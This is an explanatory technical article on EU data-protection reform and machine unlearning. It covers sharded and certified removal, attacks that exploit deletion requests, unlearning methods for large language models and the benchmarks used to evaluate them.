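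In its November 2025 proposal for the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission sought to amend the GDPR so that data would not necessarily count as personal just because someone could use it to identify a person, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Developers could have used this to argue that they cannot identify the people in their models' parameters. The European data protection authorities objected in February 2026, and the member states kept the existing definition in the position they agreed in October. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the member states want the EDPB to advise on pseudonymisation instead. The Commission had also proposed letting a body other than the EDPB interpret the definition. The member states dropped that power, which Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel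 to the Referee* (2026), an opinion piece that favoured the proposals, called unfortunate.

The member states changed their position on AI training. In April, they opposed Article 88c, the Commission's proposal on legitimate interests for AI, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. Their October text includes a version of it as Article 88bis. In noyb's *AI* (2026), the privacy campaigner Max Schrems calls this "digital expropriation", and his organisation, noyb, says the text contains no real safeguards. The article refers to people's right to object, which noyb points out they would have anyway. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the overall position, though the German objections Rudl describes mainly concerned cookies.

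If the article becomes law, a developer will have an express legal basis for storing and running the model, so whether its parameters contain personal data will matter less to the developer. The question will matter as much as before to Ana, because her rights to object and to erasure would extend to the model only if it contains her data.

The Commission's proposal on health and other sensitive data assumes that a model can contain it. The draft, as reproduced by the Council of European Dentists (CED, 2026), would lift the ban on processing such data for AI development, provided the controller takes measures to avoid collecting it. A controller that still finds sensitive data in a training dataset or in the model must remove it. If removal would take disproportionate effort, the controller may instead keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. In that case, a provider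 that found Ana's diagnosis in its model's parameters could lawfully leave it there and suppress the output. White reports that the member states also want to allow sensitive data in training, with new safeguards.

Until the European Parliament and the member states agree on a final text, European regulators will assess Ana's erasure request under the existing GDPR and the EDPB's test. Under those rules, a developer that cannot show its model is anonymous has to explain how it will deal with her data in the parameters.

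## Removing a person's influence from a model

Retraining a large model from scratch for every deletion request would be too slow and expensive. Since 2015, researchers have looked for procedures that need less computation and provably give the same or nearly the same result. They have found good ones for simple models, but for large neural networks the strongest proofs still apply only if the developer planned for deletion before training.

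### What counts as exact removal

Researchers call the training data to be removed the forget set, and the remaining data the retain set. Training starts from random parameter values and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on identical data give different parameters. Removal therefore can't be judged by whether the model's parameters match those of a model trained on the retain set alone.

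Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, therefore compare probabilities instead of single models. Removing Ana's data x from a model trained on dataset D is exact if, for every set T of possible models,

P[remove(train(D), x) is in T] = P[train(D without x) is in T]

If engineers repeated both procedures thousands of times, they would get the same spread of models from each. The guarantee applies to the procedure, and nobody can confirm it by looking at one model's parameters, because a model that never trained on Ana's data could by chance have the same parameters as one that did. Bourtoule and colleagues treat a correctly implemented training program as the evidence that the guarantee holds.

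Exact removal is easy for some systems. If a clinic publishes only the sum of its patients' ages, it can subtract Ana's age. A nearest-neighbour classifier labels a new case by finding the most similar stored records, so deleting Ana's record removes all trace of her. In 2015, Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang extended the subtraction method to any model that can be computed from a fixed list of sums over the data. Neural networks don't fit this pattern, since each training step depends on the ones before it.

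In theory, subtraction works for one more family. Bermudez, Perlaza and Esnaola (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Gibbs Supervised Learning Algorithms*, study procedures that draw a model at random and favour models with low error:

probability of model θ is proportional to Q(θ) × exp(−total error of θ on the data ÷ τ)

Here Q is a starting preference among models and τ sets how random the draw is. The total error is a sum over examples, so multiplying each model's probability by exp(error on Ana's data ÷ τ) cancels her part and leaves exactly the probabilities given by the retain set alone. The calculation uses only her data and the original probabilities. But a developer normally has one trained model, not the probabilities of all the models that training might have produced. Drawing exactly from such a distribution over billions of parameters also isn't practical.

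### Sharded training

Bourtoule and colleagues' method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), reduces the computation needed for retraining by limiting how far each example's influence can spread.

1. Engineers divide the dataset at random into S shards and put each example in only one of them.
2. They train a separate model on each shard. The models never exchange gradients, so Ana's data can affect only the model trained on her shard.
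3. Within a shard, they divide the data into slices. The program trains on slice 1, then on slices 1 and 2, and so on, and saves the parameters before adding each new slice.
4. To answer a query, every model makes a prediction and the system takes a majority vote.
5. When Ana withdraws, the engineers delete her data, load the parameters saved just before her slice went in, and retrain that one model from there.

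The voting rule must not itself learn from the training data, or the engineers might have to retrain it too.

How much work slicing saves depends on where Ana's data is. Suppose a shard has four slices and the program makes the same number of passes at each stage. The stages then take 1, 2, 3 and 4 units of work, or 10 in total.

| Slice with Ana's data | Stages to repeat | Share of the shard's training to repeat |
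|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 4 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 to 4 | 90% |
| 3 | 3 and 4 | 70% |
| 4 | 4 | 40% |

The average is 75%, and it falls towards two thirds as the number of slices grows. Bourtoule and colleagues give a best-case speed-up of (R + 1)/2 for R slices, which is 2.5 times here, but it applies only when the data is in the last slice. Slicing also takes storage. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, the developer keeps about 1,000 copies of model parameters. When Ana withdraws, the developer must also delete the copies saved after her slice was added.

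Sharding saves more than slicing as long as few people ask. If requests fall on shards at random, any one request misses a given shard with probability 1 − 1/S, and K requests all miss it with probability (1 − 1/S)^K. So the expected number of shards to retrain is

S × (1 − (1 − 1/S)^K)

| Requests handled together | Share of the system to retrain, 20 shards | Share of the system to retrain, 1,000 shards |
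|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 64% | 2% |
| 60 | 95% | 6% |
| 100 | 99% | 10% |

With 20 shards, processing a hundred requests together eliminates almost all of the saving, even if the dataset covers a million people and only one in 10,000 has asked. Bourtoule and colleagues put the limit at about three requests per shard. Retraining immediately after each request would always save 95% compared with retraining everything each time, but few developers would do that, since the GDPR gives them at least a month to respond, during which they can collect requests.

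Using more shards speeds up retraining, but each model then trains on less data. Bourtoule and colleagues used 20 shards of 50 slices. The method was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining for 8 requests on shopping records and 2.45 times as fast for 18 requests on photos of house numbers, and accuracy on these two simple tasks fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories of images, it was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 requests, and the share of images with the right category among the model's top five guesses fell by 19.45 percentage points. Each ImageNet shard had only about 64 images per category, which is too few to train a good model.

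Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the accuracy loss on ImageNet to about two percentage points with transfer learning, which means starting from a model already trained on other data. The removal guarantee then covers only the training done on top of that model. If Ana's photo was in the data used to train the starting model, it still influences the final model after her shard is retrained.

SISA would be hard to apply to a language model. A developer could average the next-token probabilities of 20 models, each trained on a twentieth of the data, but would have to run all 20 for every token. Language models also get much of their ability from the size of their training data, so the 20 models would probably be much worse than one trained on all of it.

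The arithmetic also holds only if each request concerns one shard. If Ana wrote 20 forum posts and the engineers scattered them at random over 20 shards, they would have to retrain about 64% of the system to fulfill her request. They can avoid this by keeping each person's data together, if they can tell whose it is. With a web crawl, they often can't tell, and the post by the forum user who quoted her phone number may be in a different shard.

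A developer that can predict who will request deletion may reduce retraining further by grouping those people's data. Bourtoule and colleagues simulated a company that received more deletion requests from some countries than others because privacy laws and attitudes differed. Grouping the data by likelihood of deletion reduced the expected retraining, with little or no loss of accuracy on simple tasks.

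### Modules that a contributor can withdraw

SISA assigns data to shards at random, but a developer could instead give each contributor a separate part of the model. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit laboratory, did this in 2025 with FlexOlmo, a language model with up to 37 billion parameters. FlexOlmo is a mixture of experts, meaning that a small component called a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks called experts.

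The institute first trains a shared model on public data. Each contributor then takes a copy, trains an expert on its own data without showing that data to anyone, and hands over the expert. The institute joins the experts and their router entries without further joint training. To withdraw a contributor's data, the institute removes that contributor's expert and router entry, and the rest of the model works as before. The model needs no retraining because no other expert trained on that data.

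A publisher could use this arrangement to license its archive for a year and then leave. The deletion is as exact as SISA's as long as nobody trains the joined model further, because later training would mix the experts' influence. The contributor also has to trust the institute to delete the expert rather than only switch it off.

This modular design would help Ana much less, because each module belongs to whoever supplied its data. If the forum had contributed its archive as one expert, it could withdraw the whole archive, but Ana could not withdraw her own post. The forum would have to retrain its expert without her post, though this would take much less computation than retraining the whole model. If a crawler had instead collected her post for the public dataset, the post would have influenced the shared model that every expert started from, and removing that influence would mean rebuilding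 the shared model and all the experts.

### Certified removal

Developers who trained a single model in the ordinary way need some other method, and some researchers settle for a result that is provably close to retraining. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, define (ε, δ)-certified removal by two conditions that must hold for every set T of models, every dataset and every example x:

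P[remove(train(D), x) is in T] ≤ e^ε × P[train(D without x) is in T] + δ

P[train(D without x) is in T] ≤ e^ε × P[remove(train(D), x) is in T] + δ

The number ε limits how much more likely any outcome can be after removal than after retraining, or the reverse, and δ allows for a small chance that this limit fails. If both are zero, the removal is exact. Guo and colleagues mostly use ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, so an outcome can be up to about 2.7 times as likely after removal as after retraining.

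These numbers limit what a membership test can achieve. Suppose a tester sees only the final model and wants to know whether it once trained on Ana's conversation. If the test wrongly flags 1% of models that never trained on it, it can correctly flag at most about 2.7% of models that trained on it and then had its influence removed. This holds for every possible test.

The definition resembles differential privacy, which bounds how much any one record can change the result of training. If a model is already differentially private, the developer meets the definition without changing anything when Ana withdraws. Bourtoule and colleagues object that people who ask for deletion expect none of their influence to remain, and any ε above zero leaves some. Guo and colleagues think guarantees weaker than their own might satisfy people in practice. The law doesn't settle the matter, since the EDPB's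 test for an anonymous model sets no numerical threshold.

Removing a person's influence takes more than bringing the parameters close to those of a retrained model. Guo and colleagues give an example of a linear model in which one parameter responds to a feature found in a single record. Suppose that record is Ana's. If the developer retrains without it, the parameter is exactly zero. If an approximate method shrinks the parameter to 0.001, the model gives almost the same answers, but anyone who sees the parameter can tell that her record was there.

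The same problem affects a shortcut that *FUNU* (Li, Ye and Hu, 2025) proposes for reducing the number of requests to process. The method skips a request if enough similar records remain, because removing the data would then hardly change the model's output. In the paper's example of a recommender system, ten users have similar purchases to Amy and nobody has similar purchases to Bob, so the system removes Bob's data and leaves Amy's in. The paper proves a bound on how far the outputs can differ from a retrained model's, but this is a weaker guarantee than certified removal. Amy's data also stays in only because other users resemble her, so if those ten users leave next year, the developer will have to reconsider her request.

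### The Newton step and the deletion budget

The certified method of Guo and colleagues works on linear models, which multiply each feature of the input by a parameter and add up the results. For these models, training looks for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped error function. Removing Ana's data changes the shape of the bowl slightly and moves its lowest point. A Newton step estimates the new lowest point in one calculation:

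new w = w + H⁻¹ × Δ

Here w stands for the trained parameters, Δ is the gradient of the error on Ana's data, and H describes the curvature of the error on the remaining data.

For example, suppose a model has a single parameter, w, and training minimises the sum of its squared distances from 2, 4 and 9. The result is their average, 5. Ana's value is 9. At w = 5, the gradient of her term, (w − 9)², is 2 × (5 − 9) = −8. The other two terms have a curvature of 2 each, so H = 4. The new parameter is 5 + (−8 ÷ 4) = 3, which is the average of 2 and 4.

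The Newton step is exact here because squared error has the same curvature everywhere. In logistic regression, a common method for yes-or-no predictions, the curvature varies, so the step lands near the new lowest point but not on it. The remaining error shrinks as the dataset grows, but it could still reveal something about Ana. Guo and colleagues hide it by adding a random tilt to the bowl during the original training. The error then looks like the effect of a slightly different random tilt, so nobody can tell which caused it.

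Each removal adds a little error, and the random tilt can hide only a limited amount. The software therefore keeps a running upper bound on the total error. When the bound exceeds a limit, which depends on ε, δ and the size of the tilt, the developer has to retrain from scratch on the remaining data. A larger tilt allows more removals but makes the model less accurate.

In a scene-recognition test on a million photos, the method could handle over 10,000 removals, about 1% of the dataset, if accuracy was allowed to drop from 88.6% to 83.3%. Each removal took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for retraining. The actual error was far below the calculated bound, so proving a tighter bound would allow more removals from the same model.

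Removing people with unusual data uses up the budget faster. When Guo and colleagues removed handwritten digits from a model, oddly shaped digits changed the parameters most and typical ones least. Models also tend to memorise unusual examples more, so removing the people with the most reason to ask for it probably uses the most budget. Removing many people in one step is faster, but the worst-case error then grows with the square of the number of people rather than in proportion to it.

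### The current reach for deep networks

The photos in that test had first gone through a neural network trained on a billion Instagram images. Guo and colleagues removed data only from the linear model on top and treated the network underneath as public. A developer could do the same for a small classifier built on a language model, such as one that sorts customers' messages by topic. That would not remove the influence of Ana's forum post, which is in the language model itself.

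If the data for the underlying network is private too, the developer can train the network with differential privacy and add the two values of ε together. Guo and colleagues tried this on the house-number photos. At ε of about 0.1, with room for ten removals, accuracy was 71.2%, compared with 22.7% for a network trained entirely with differential privacy. Removing data from the top layer took 0.27 seconds, while retraining the network took over an hour and a half. However, 71.2% is still poor for reading single digits, so the guarantee comes with a large loss of accuracy.

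Their method does not cover the network itself, because a deep network's error function has many valleys instead of one. A Newton step moves the model towards the bottom of its current valley. If the developer had trained without Ana's data, the model might have ended up in a different valley, and ruling that out requires knowledge of the error function that nobody normally has.

Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan wrote in *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* (2025) that efficient certified methods were still lacking for error functions that are not bowl-shaped. Cianfarani and Cohen judged in October 2026 that removal was possible in principle but that the methods were not yet suitable for large-scale use. This leaves developers of large language models with two options that have solid guarantees, retraining and a modular design chosen in advance. Many faster methods exist, but they rely on tests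 rather than proofs.

Lu and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Cherapanamjeri and colleagues that exact removal from even a simple model, a linear classifier, requires the developer to store the entire dataset. To be able to remove one person, the developer has to keep everybody else's records, which conflicts with the advice to delete data that it no longer needs.

Lu and colleagues avoid this by assuming a weaker attacker, who can get only what the system still stores after the deletion. The usual definition protects Ana even from someone who has all the other training data and can retrain the model for comparison. Suppose a company picks 1,000 of its 100,000 records, trains on those and deletes the rest. Under the new definition, the company need not change the model if one of the other 99,000 people withdraws, and if one of the 1,000 does, it retrains on the remaining 999. This fails the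 usual definition, because proper retraining would have picked a fresh 1,000. The new definition seems reasonable for a company that stores little. A language model developer that keeps its training snapshot would gain nothing, since the two definitions are equally strict when the system stores everything.

Other researchers avoid using the full retain set for practical reasons. In *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality*, Xie, Zhang and Li (2026) estimate the result of retraining from the original model, the forget set and a small sample of the retain set. For squared error, they prove that no method with the same information can do essentially better. Their goal is to correct a model for bad or biased data, and they do not require the result to be indistinguishable from a model that never had that data. Their method could undo the effect of a batch of faulty records, but it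 gives Ana no certificate.

### People who react to updates

Most removal guarantees assume that people decide whether to withdraw without looking at what the model does. Suppose Ana tests a chatbot in March and it doesn't print her phone number. The provider then updates the model several times to remove other people's data. In June the chatbot prints her number, so she asks for removal. Researchers call her request adaptive because it depends on the earlier updates.

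Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning*, showed that SISA's guarantee fails when requests are adaptive, meaning that they depend on the models already trained. Suppose a developer randomly assigns 20 people's data to two shards, ten in each. The model trained on shard 1 repeats personal details, so all ten people in that shard withdraw, leaving only the ten in shard 2. If the developer had trained from scratch on those ten people, randomly assigning each to a shard, the chance of all ten landing in the same shard would have been 1 in 512. The system therefore differs noticeably from a retrained one, even though the engineers followed every step correctly. If the people who withdrew had decided to leave before seeing any model, the shard assignments of those who stayed would have been as random as in a fresh training run.

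To limit how much users' deletion requests can depend on how the data is arranged, a system can choose the shards independently of each other, so that the same record can be in several or none, and hide the arrangement. According to *Machine Unlearning* (2023), a survey, Gupta and colleagues combine the shard models' predictions in a differentially private way, so users learn very little about who is in which shard. The added noise reduces accuracy somewhat, and a record in several shards takes longer to remove.

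### People who act together

Cianfarani and Cohen distinguish adaptive requests from collective ones, in which people use knowledge of the whole training set to choose whose data to withdraw. They imagine a guild of romance authors whose members vote to withdraw their books from a model together. A data union could withdraw its members' data in the same way, as a kind of strike. To find out how much harm collective requests could do, Cianfarani and Cohen assume the requesters want to make the model as inaccurate as possible.

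Suppose a simple model gives the right answer for any group of people it has seen in training and guesses for the rest. The population consists of two equal groups, and requesters may delete half as many records as the dataset contains on average. The number of records from each group varies by chance, and the model gets worse only if every record from one group is deleted. Requesters who can see the dataset pick the smaller group and succeed three times in four. People deciding separately have to guess which group is smaller, and they succeed half the time. Coordination therefore raises the expected increase in the error rate from 12.5 to 18.75 percentage points.

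Cianfarani and Cohen found a smaller advantage of at least 6% for people who decide individually but can watch the updates. Requesters who know the whole dataset and can work out the best plan gain nothing from watching, because after full retraining only the final set of deletions matters.

In practice, nobody can work out the best plan for a realistic dataset, so reacting to updates helps a great deal. The researchers trained image classifiers on 25,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, then deleted 9,000 of the images in batches of 1,000 and retrained after each batch.

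| How the requesters chose pictures | Accuracy after 9,000 deletions |
|---|---|
| At random | 83.2% |
| By Shapley value, in an order fixed at the start | 81.6% |
| By Shapley value, recalculated as the dataset shrank | 62.7% |

Recalculating the records' values matters because a record becomes much more valuable once similar ones have been removed, and requesters working from the original list miss this change. The researchers used a fast approximation of the Shapley value, which probably made the fixed order look weaker than it should have.

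The harm also depended on how the developer removed the data. SCRUB, an approximate method that trains the model to give different outputs from the original model on the forget set, barely lost accuracy when the order of requests was fixed, and lost much less than retraining did when the requesters adapted. But SCRUB comes with no proof that it removes the data's influence, and it may lose less accuracy partly because it leaves more of that influence in the model.

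These are worst cases from one small network and one dataset. People withdraw their data for privacy, not to damage a classifier. A developer could also replace the lost data with new examples, which the experiments did not allow. Still, the results show that the usual tests, which use randomly chosen forget sets, can make a removal method look safer than it is.

### Deletions that expose the people who stay

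Removing one person's data can reveal another person's. Suppose a website publishes the median age of five members, who are 30, 34, 41, 52 and 60, so the median is 41. When the 60-year-old leaves, the site correctly publishes the median of the remaining four. Its rule is to use the lower of the two middle values, so it publishes 34. The person who left now knows that another member, who did not ask to be removed, is 34.

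One could blame the median itself, which always reveals somebody's exact age. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, answer this with a theorem. They prove that there is a task for which both of the following are true:

1. If nobody deletes anything, an algorithm can perform the task with strong differential privacy, so its output reveals very little about any one person.
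2. If the operator performs the task again after each deletion, as perfect retraining requires, an attacker who controls a small number of records can reconstruct almost the entire dataset by deleting those records one after another.

The number of records the attacker needs must grow with the dataset, but it can grow arbitrarily slowly. The attacker only has to contribute some records, see the published result after each deletion, and combine the results. In the task that the researchers construct, the number of records of a special type determines which statistics about everyone else the operator has to publish. Each published batch contains enough noise to be harmless on its own. But by withdrawing special records, the attacker makes the operator publish one batch after another, and together the batches reveal almost everything.

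The theorem applies to any definition of removal that perfect retraining satisfies, including exact removal, certified removal and the adaptive guarantees of Gupta and colleagues. It does not show that every model leaks in this way, and its task is artificial. Part 1 uses a looser form of differential privacy than researchers normally accept, and under the usual form the attacker needs more records.

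Cohen and colleagues simulated a common clustering algorithm that sorts numbers into two groups and publishes each group's average. Deleting one number can shift the boundary between the groups, which can move somebody else's number from one group to the other. An attacker who compares the old and new averages can often work out exactly what that number was. Cianfarani and Cohen also describe a membership inference experiment by Carlini and colleagues, in which other training examples became easier to detect after the researchers removed the ones that were easiest to detect. Nobody has demonstrated the full reconstruction attack on a chatbot, but a provider that keeps releasing updated models after deletions gives users the kind of before-and-after comparison that the attack relies on.

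Cohen and colleagues propose a requirement called undeleted safety. Everything the operator publishes after the deletions must be deducible from the original result and the deleted records alone. Exact medians fail this requirement, but a noisy total can meet it. For instance, a hospital could publish the total of its patients' bills once, with random noise added. When a patient withdraws, it subtracts their bill from the published total without looking at the other bills again. The updates then reveal nothing more about the patients who stay, and the error does not grow with the number of deletions.

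Undeleted safety doesn't protect the person whose data is deleted. Anyone who compares the totals from before and after a patient leaves can work out that patient's exact bill. Cohen and colleagues accept this because the patient chose to withdraw and can weigh the risk, but few people who request deletion would expect the request to reveal their data.

Three of the same researchers took a stricter line later that year in *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (Kaplan, Kohen and colleagues, 2026). They argue that perfect retraining only keeps the results consistent with the remaining data and should not count as a privacy guarantee. They set two separate requirements. After a person's data is deleted, all later results must be distributed as if it had never been there. The whole series of published results, from before and after the deletion, must also be differentially private,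 which protects both the people who leave and those who stay.

Researchers have shown that for sums, histograms and some clustering methods, an algorithm can be both private and consistent with almost no loss of accuracy compared with one that is only private. Their algorithms add noise that doesn't depend on the data, so the noise contains no information about anyone whose data has been removed. For counting the distinct values in a dataset, a method that is only private can be very accurate when the data is easy to count, but one that is also consistent must have large errors even then. Nobody has yet built a private and consistent algorithm for a neural network.

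For now, a provider can reduce the exposure by handling deletions in batches and releasing updated models less often. Attackers then have fewer results to compare, and people have fewer updates to react to. Batching also suits sharded training, where several requests in the same shard need only one retraining, but Ana waits longer for her data to be removed. If the developer plans to publish the model's parameters after a single round of deletions, she might test the model beforehand, find nothing and decide not to ask for deletion. Removing other people's data could then cause the published model to print her number, with no later round to remove it.

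## Unlearning and output suppression in large language models

A developer that trained a large language model in the ordinary way can retrain it without a person's data. Two other options take less computation. The developer can train the finished model a little further so that it stops producing certain content, or control what the surrounding system shows to users. Neither of these comes with a proof that the data no longer influences the model.

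### Why the guarantees do not carry over

Exact methods such as sharding have to be in place before training, so only approximate ones could help with a model that has already been trained. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that nearly all the approximate methods that come with proofs were designed for classifiers, and that these methods take a great deal of computation to run on a large language model.

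Defining the forget set is also difficult. In a classifier it is usually a list of records, but in a language model the target is often a concept or a body of knowledge that many documents share, according to the survey *Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026). To remove Ana's phone number, the developer would have to find her advert, the replies that quote it and any copies on other sites. Liu adds that it is often unclear how a model should behave after unlearning. If a model forgets who Joe Biden is, it could refuse to answer, guess or invent somebody. He therefore thinks that removing pretraining data from large models may have to rely on tests instead of proofs.

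Ana's health conversation is easier to remove if the provider used it only for fine-tuning. If the provider kept the pretrained model from before that stage, it can find the conversation by account number and repeat the fine-tuning from that model without the conversation. This is exact removal, and it takes a fraction of the computation of full retraining.

### Training a model to forget

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training. The program shifts the parameters in the direction that makes the forget set harder to predict:

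new θ = θ + η × g

Here g is the gradient of the error on the forget set. The program is minimising this loss:

gradient ascent loss = average of log p

where p is the probability that the model gives to a text in the forget set. This loss has no lowest point. When p falls from 0.9 to 0.001, log p falls from −0.1 to −6.9, and it can go on falling forever. The program therefore keeps changing the parameters long after the model has stopped producing the text, and since those parameters also serve everything else the model does, it may end up writing nonsense.

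Developers usually add a second term to limit the damage:

total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss

The retain loss can be the ordinary training error on the retain set, and combining this with the forget loss is called gradient difference. The retain loss can also measure how much the model's predictions on the retain set differ from the original model's. The weight λ sets how much the retain loss counts relative to the forget loss.

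Negative preference optimisation (NPO), introduced in 2024, changes the forget loss itself:

NPO loss = (2/β) × average of log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

Here p₀ is the probability that the original model gave to the text, and β controls how sharply the effect fades. This loss approaches zero as p does, so it has a floor. With β = 1, each training step pushes as hard as gradient ascent at first and then progressively less:

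| Probability of the text compared with the original model | Push, as a share of gradient ascent's |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100% |
| One half | 67% |
| One tenth | 18% |
| One hundredth | 2% |

In *SoK*, a survey of unlearning methods, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) note a proof that NPO drifts towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent.

Another method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), scrambles the model's internal calculations. Each layer of a language model turns every token into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and passes it to the next layer. RMU picks a layer and trains the model on two terms:

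forget loss = average of ‖z − c·u‖²

retain loss = average of ‖z − z₀‖²

z is the representation of a token, z₀ is the representation the original model would have computed, u is a random direction and c is a scale. Training pushes every representation on the forget set towards the same meaningless point, c·u, and keeps those on the retain set close to z₀. The later layers then receive much the same input whatever the forgotten text was about.

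Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026) argue in *Forget What Comes Next* that forgetting does not require such a complete collapse. Their method, PINT, makes each representation statistically independent of the token that should follow it. A model that has forgotten that a person's father was a florist may still name an occupation, but its internal state should give no clue to the right one. Their forget loss is a standard measure of dependence that equals zero only when two quantities are independent. They proved that this measure, multiplied by a factor for the complexity of the model's predictions, limits how many forgotten tokens the model can predict beyond chance. The bound applies to a finished model, so the developer learns how tight it is only after unlearning.

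Developers can also train an adapter, a small add-on, and leave the original parameters frozen. A common type, the low-rank adapter, adds the product of two thin grids of numbers to a large one:

new W = W + B × A

If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million parameters, while B and A with a width of 8 hold 65,536 in total. The developer can train the adapter with any of the forget losses above. This takes few resources, and the developer can keep a separate adapter for each request, but anyone who holds the files can detach the adapter and get the original model back. To prevent this, a developer would have to merge the adapter into W before publishing the model.

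Ren and colleagues sort unlearning methods by what their designers intended. They classify gradient ascent and NPO as attempts at removal, and RMU and add-on modules as suppression. They also review growing evidence that the removal methods behave like suppression in practice.

### Controls outside the model

The simplest control is an output filter, which blocks any answer that contains an item on a list. A filter for a person's phone number can ignore spaces and punctuation, but a user could ask for the digits as words or in reverse order. A trained classifier can recognise more of these variants, but it will also make mistakes. Either way, the system has to store some form of the information it blocks.

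ChatGPT users discovered a filter of this kind in late November 2024. When the chatbot was about to write the name David Mayer, it stopped mid-answer and displayed an error. Users soon found other names that had the same effect, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom ChatGPT had falsely described as convicted of bribery, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor about whom it had invented an accusation of sexual harassment. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged David Mayer by mistake, and ChatGPT soon wrote the name again. Users reported that OpenAI's models still produced the blocked names when software called them directly, which suggests that the block was in the ChatGPT app.

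The block presumably spared Hood and Turley further false stories, but it was crude. Many people are called David Mayer, and none of them could use ChatGPT to draft a letter signed with their own name. A website could also have stopped ChatGPT from summarizing its pages by including a blocked name. Blocking Ana's number would do less harm because it would affect only text containing those digits.

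Software can also adjust the model's predictions as it writes. In Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Divergence Decoding*, the developer trains two small models, one with the forget set and one without it, and uses the difference between them to correct the large model:

corrected probability ∝ P × (q/p)^α

P is the large model's probability for a token, p is the probability from the small model that trained on the forget set, q is the probability from the small model that did not, and α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the large model gives the correct next digit of Ana's number a probability of 90%. The small model that trained on her advert gives that digit 80%, and the other gives it 10%. With α = 1, the corrected probability is 20%, and with α = 1.5 it is 4%. Where the two small models agree, the large model's answer does not change.

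This needs about 20% more computing power for a model with 10 billion parameters and two helpers with a billion each, though answers arrive almost as fast. The developer can train the large model to imitate the corrected predictions and then discard the helpers. Until then, the developer is running a helper that it deliberately trained on the data Ana asked it to delete.

### What the benchmarks measure

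Researchers rarely know what a commercial model has memorised, so they usually add facts to an open model and then try to remove them. TOFU (2024), the best-known benchmark for forgetting people, contains 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 fictional authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs, then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. For comparison, they fine-tune another copy on only the pairs about the remaining authors.

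TOFU's forgetting score uses the truth ratio, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to false answers and to the true one. A statistical test checks whether the ratios of the unlearned model and the comparison model could plausibly come from the same distribution, and a p-value above 0.1 counts as a pass. The test is easier to pass when the model must forget two authors rather than twenty, because the 40 questions about two authors provide little evidence of a difference. A separate utility score combines nine measurements on the remaining authors, real authors and general facts.

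MUSE, also from 2024, tests how well a model forgets documents. According to *EvoMU* (2026), one version uses BBC news articles, and the other makes a model forget the Harry Potter books while keeping what it learned from a fan wiki about them. Researchers check whether the model can still continue the passages it was meant to forget word for word or answer questions about them, and whether a membership test still detects them. MUSE also measures how unlearning is affected when forget sets grow larger or arrive one after another.

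Later benchmarks address weaknesses in these two. OpenUnlearning (2025) evaluates many methods with the same metrics and includes a membership test in its TOFU score. BLUR (2025) fine-tunes unlearned models on harmless text to see whether the forgotten material returns. cTOFU (2026) tests models on TOFU's questions in several languages. In bioS, which Shkabrii and colleagues built this year, a model must forget the occupations of invented people but remember what the same people studied.

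Benchmarks built on invented people allow controlled experiments, but they don't represent Ana's case well. Researchers add the invented facts through brief fine-tuning, whereas her advert was part of the pretraining data, along with trillions of other tokens. Other benchmarks use real people, but *Confess What You Know* (2026) notes that it is hard to isolate which of their personal information the model has memorised.

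### Early and recent scores

The early methods did badly on TOFU. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) compared several of them on the 20-author task, using a Llama 3 model with an original utility of 0.62. Gradient ascent cut utility to zero and still failed the forgetting test by a very large margin, because the model wrote nonsense, unlike a model that had never seen the authors. Gradient difference kept utility at 0.59 but forgot almost nothing. NPO came closer to passing the forgetting test, with a p-value of 0.03, but utility fell to 0.23. Only Lizzo and Heck's own method, UNLEARN, passed, with a p-value of 0.26 and a utility of 0.60.

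Recent results are much better. Merchant and Levy tested the 20-author task on a model with 8 billion parameters, using the OpenUnlearning scores. They tuned each method's settings, which partly explains why the older methods look stronger here. Higher scores are better, and utility is relative to the original model.

| Model | Forgetting | Resistance to membership tests | Utility | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
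| Original | 0.01 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Retrained without the authors | 0.53 | 0.98 | 1.03 | 0.78 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| NPO | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| RMU | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Divergence decoding, as in the formula above | 0.56 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Divergence decoding, by rank | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Divergence decoding, trained into the model | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.73 |

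The rank version, which suppresses the tokens on which the models disagree most, scores higher overall than the retrained model. This doesn't make it better than retraining, because it avoids the forgotten answers more than a model that had never seen them would, and that avoidance can be a sign that someone asked for a deletion. Divergence decoding was less effective on MUSE's word-for-word test than on TOFU, and Merchant and Levy think simple filters can be especially strong on the MUSE test.

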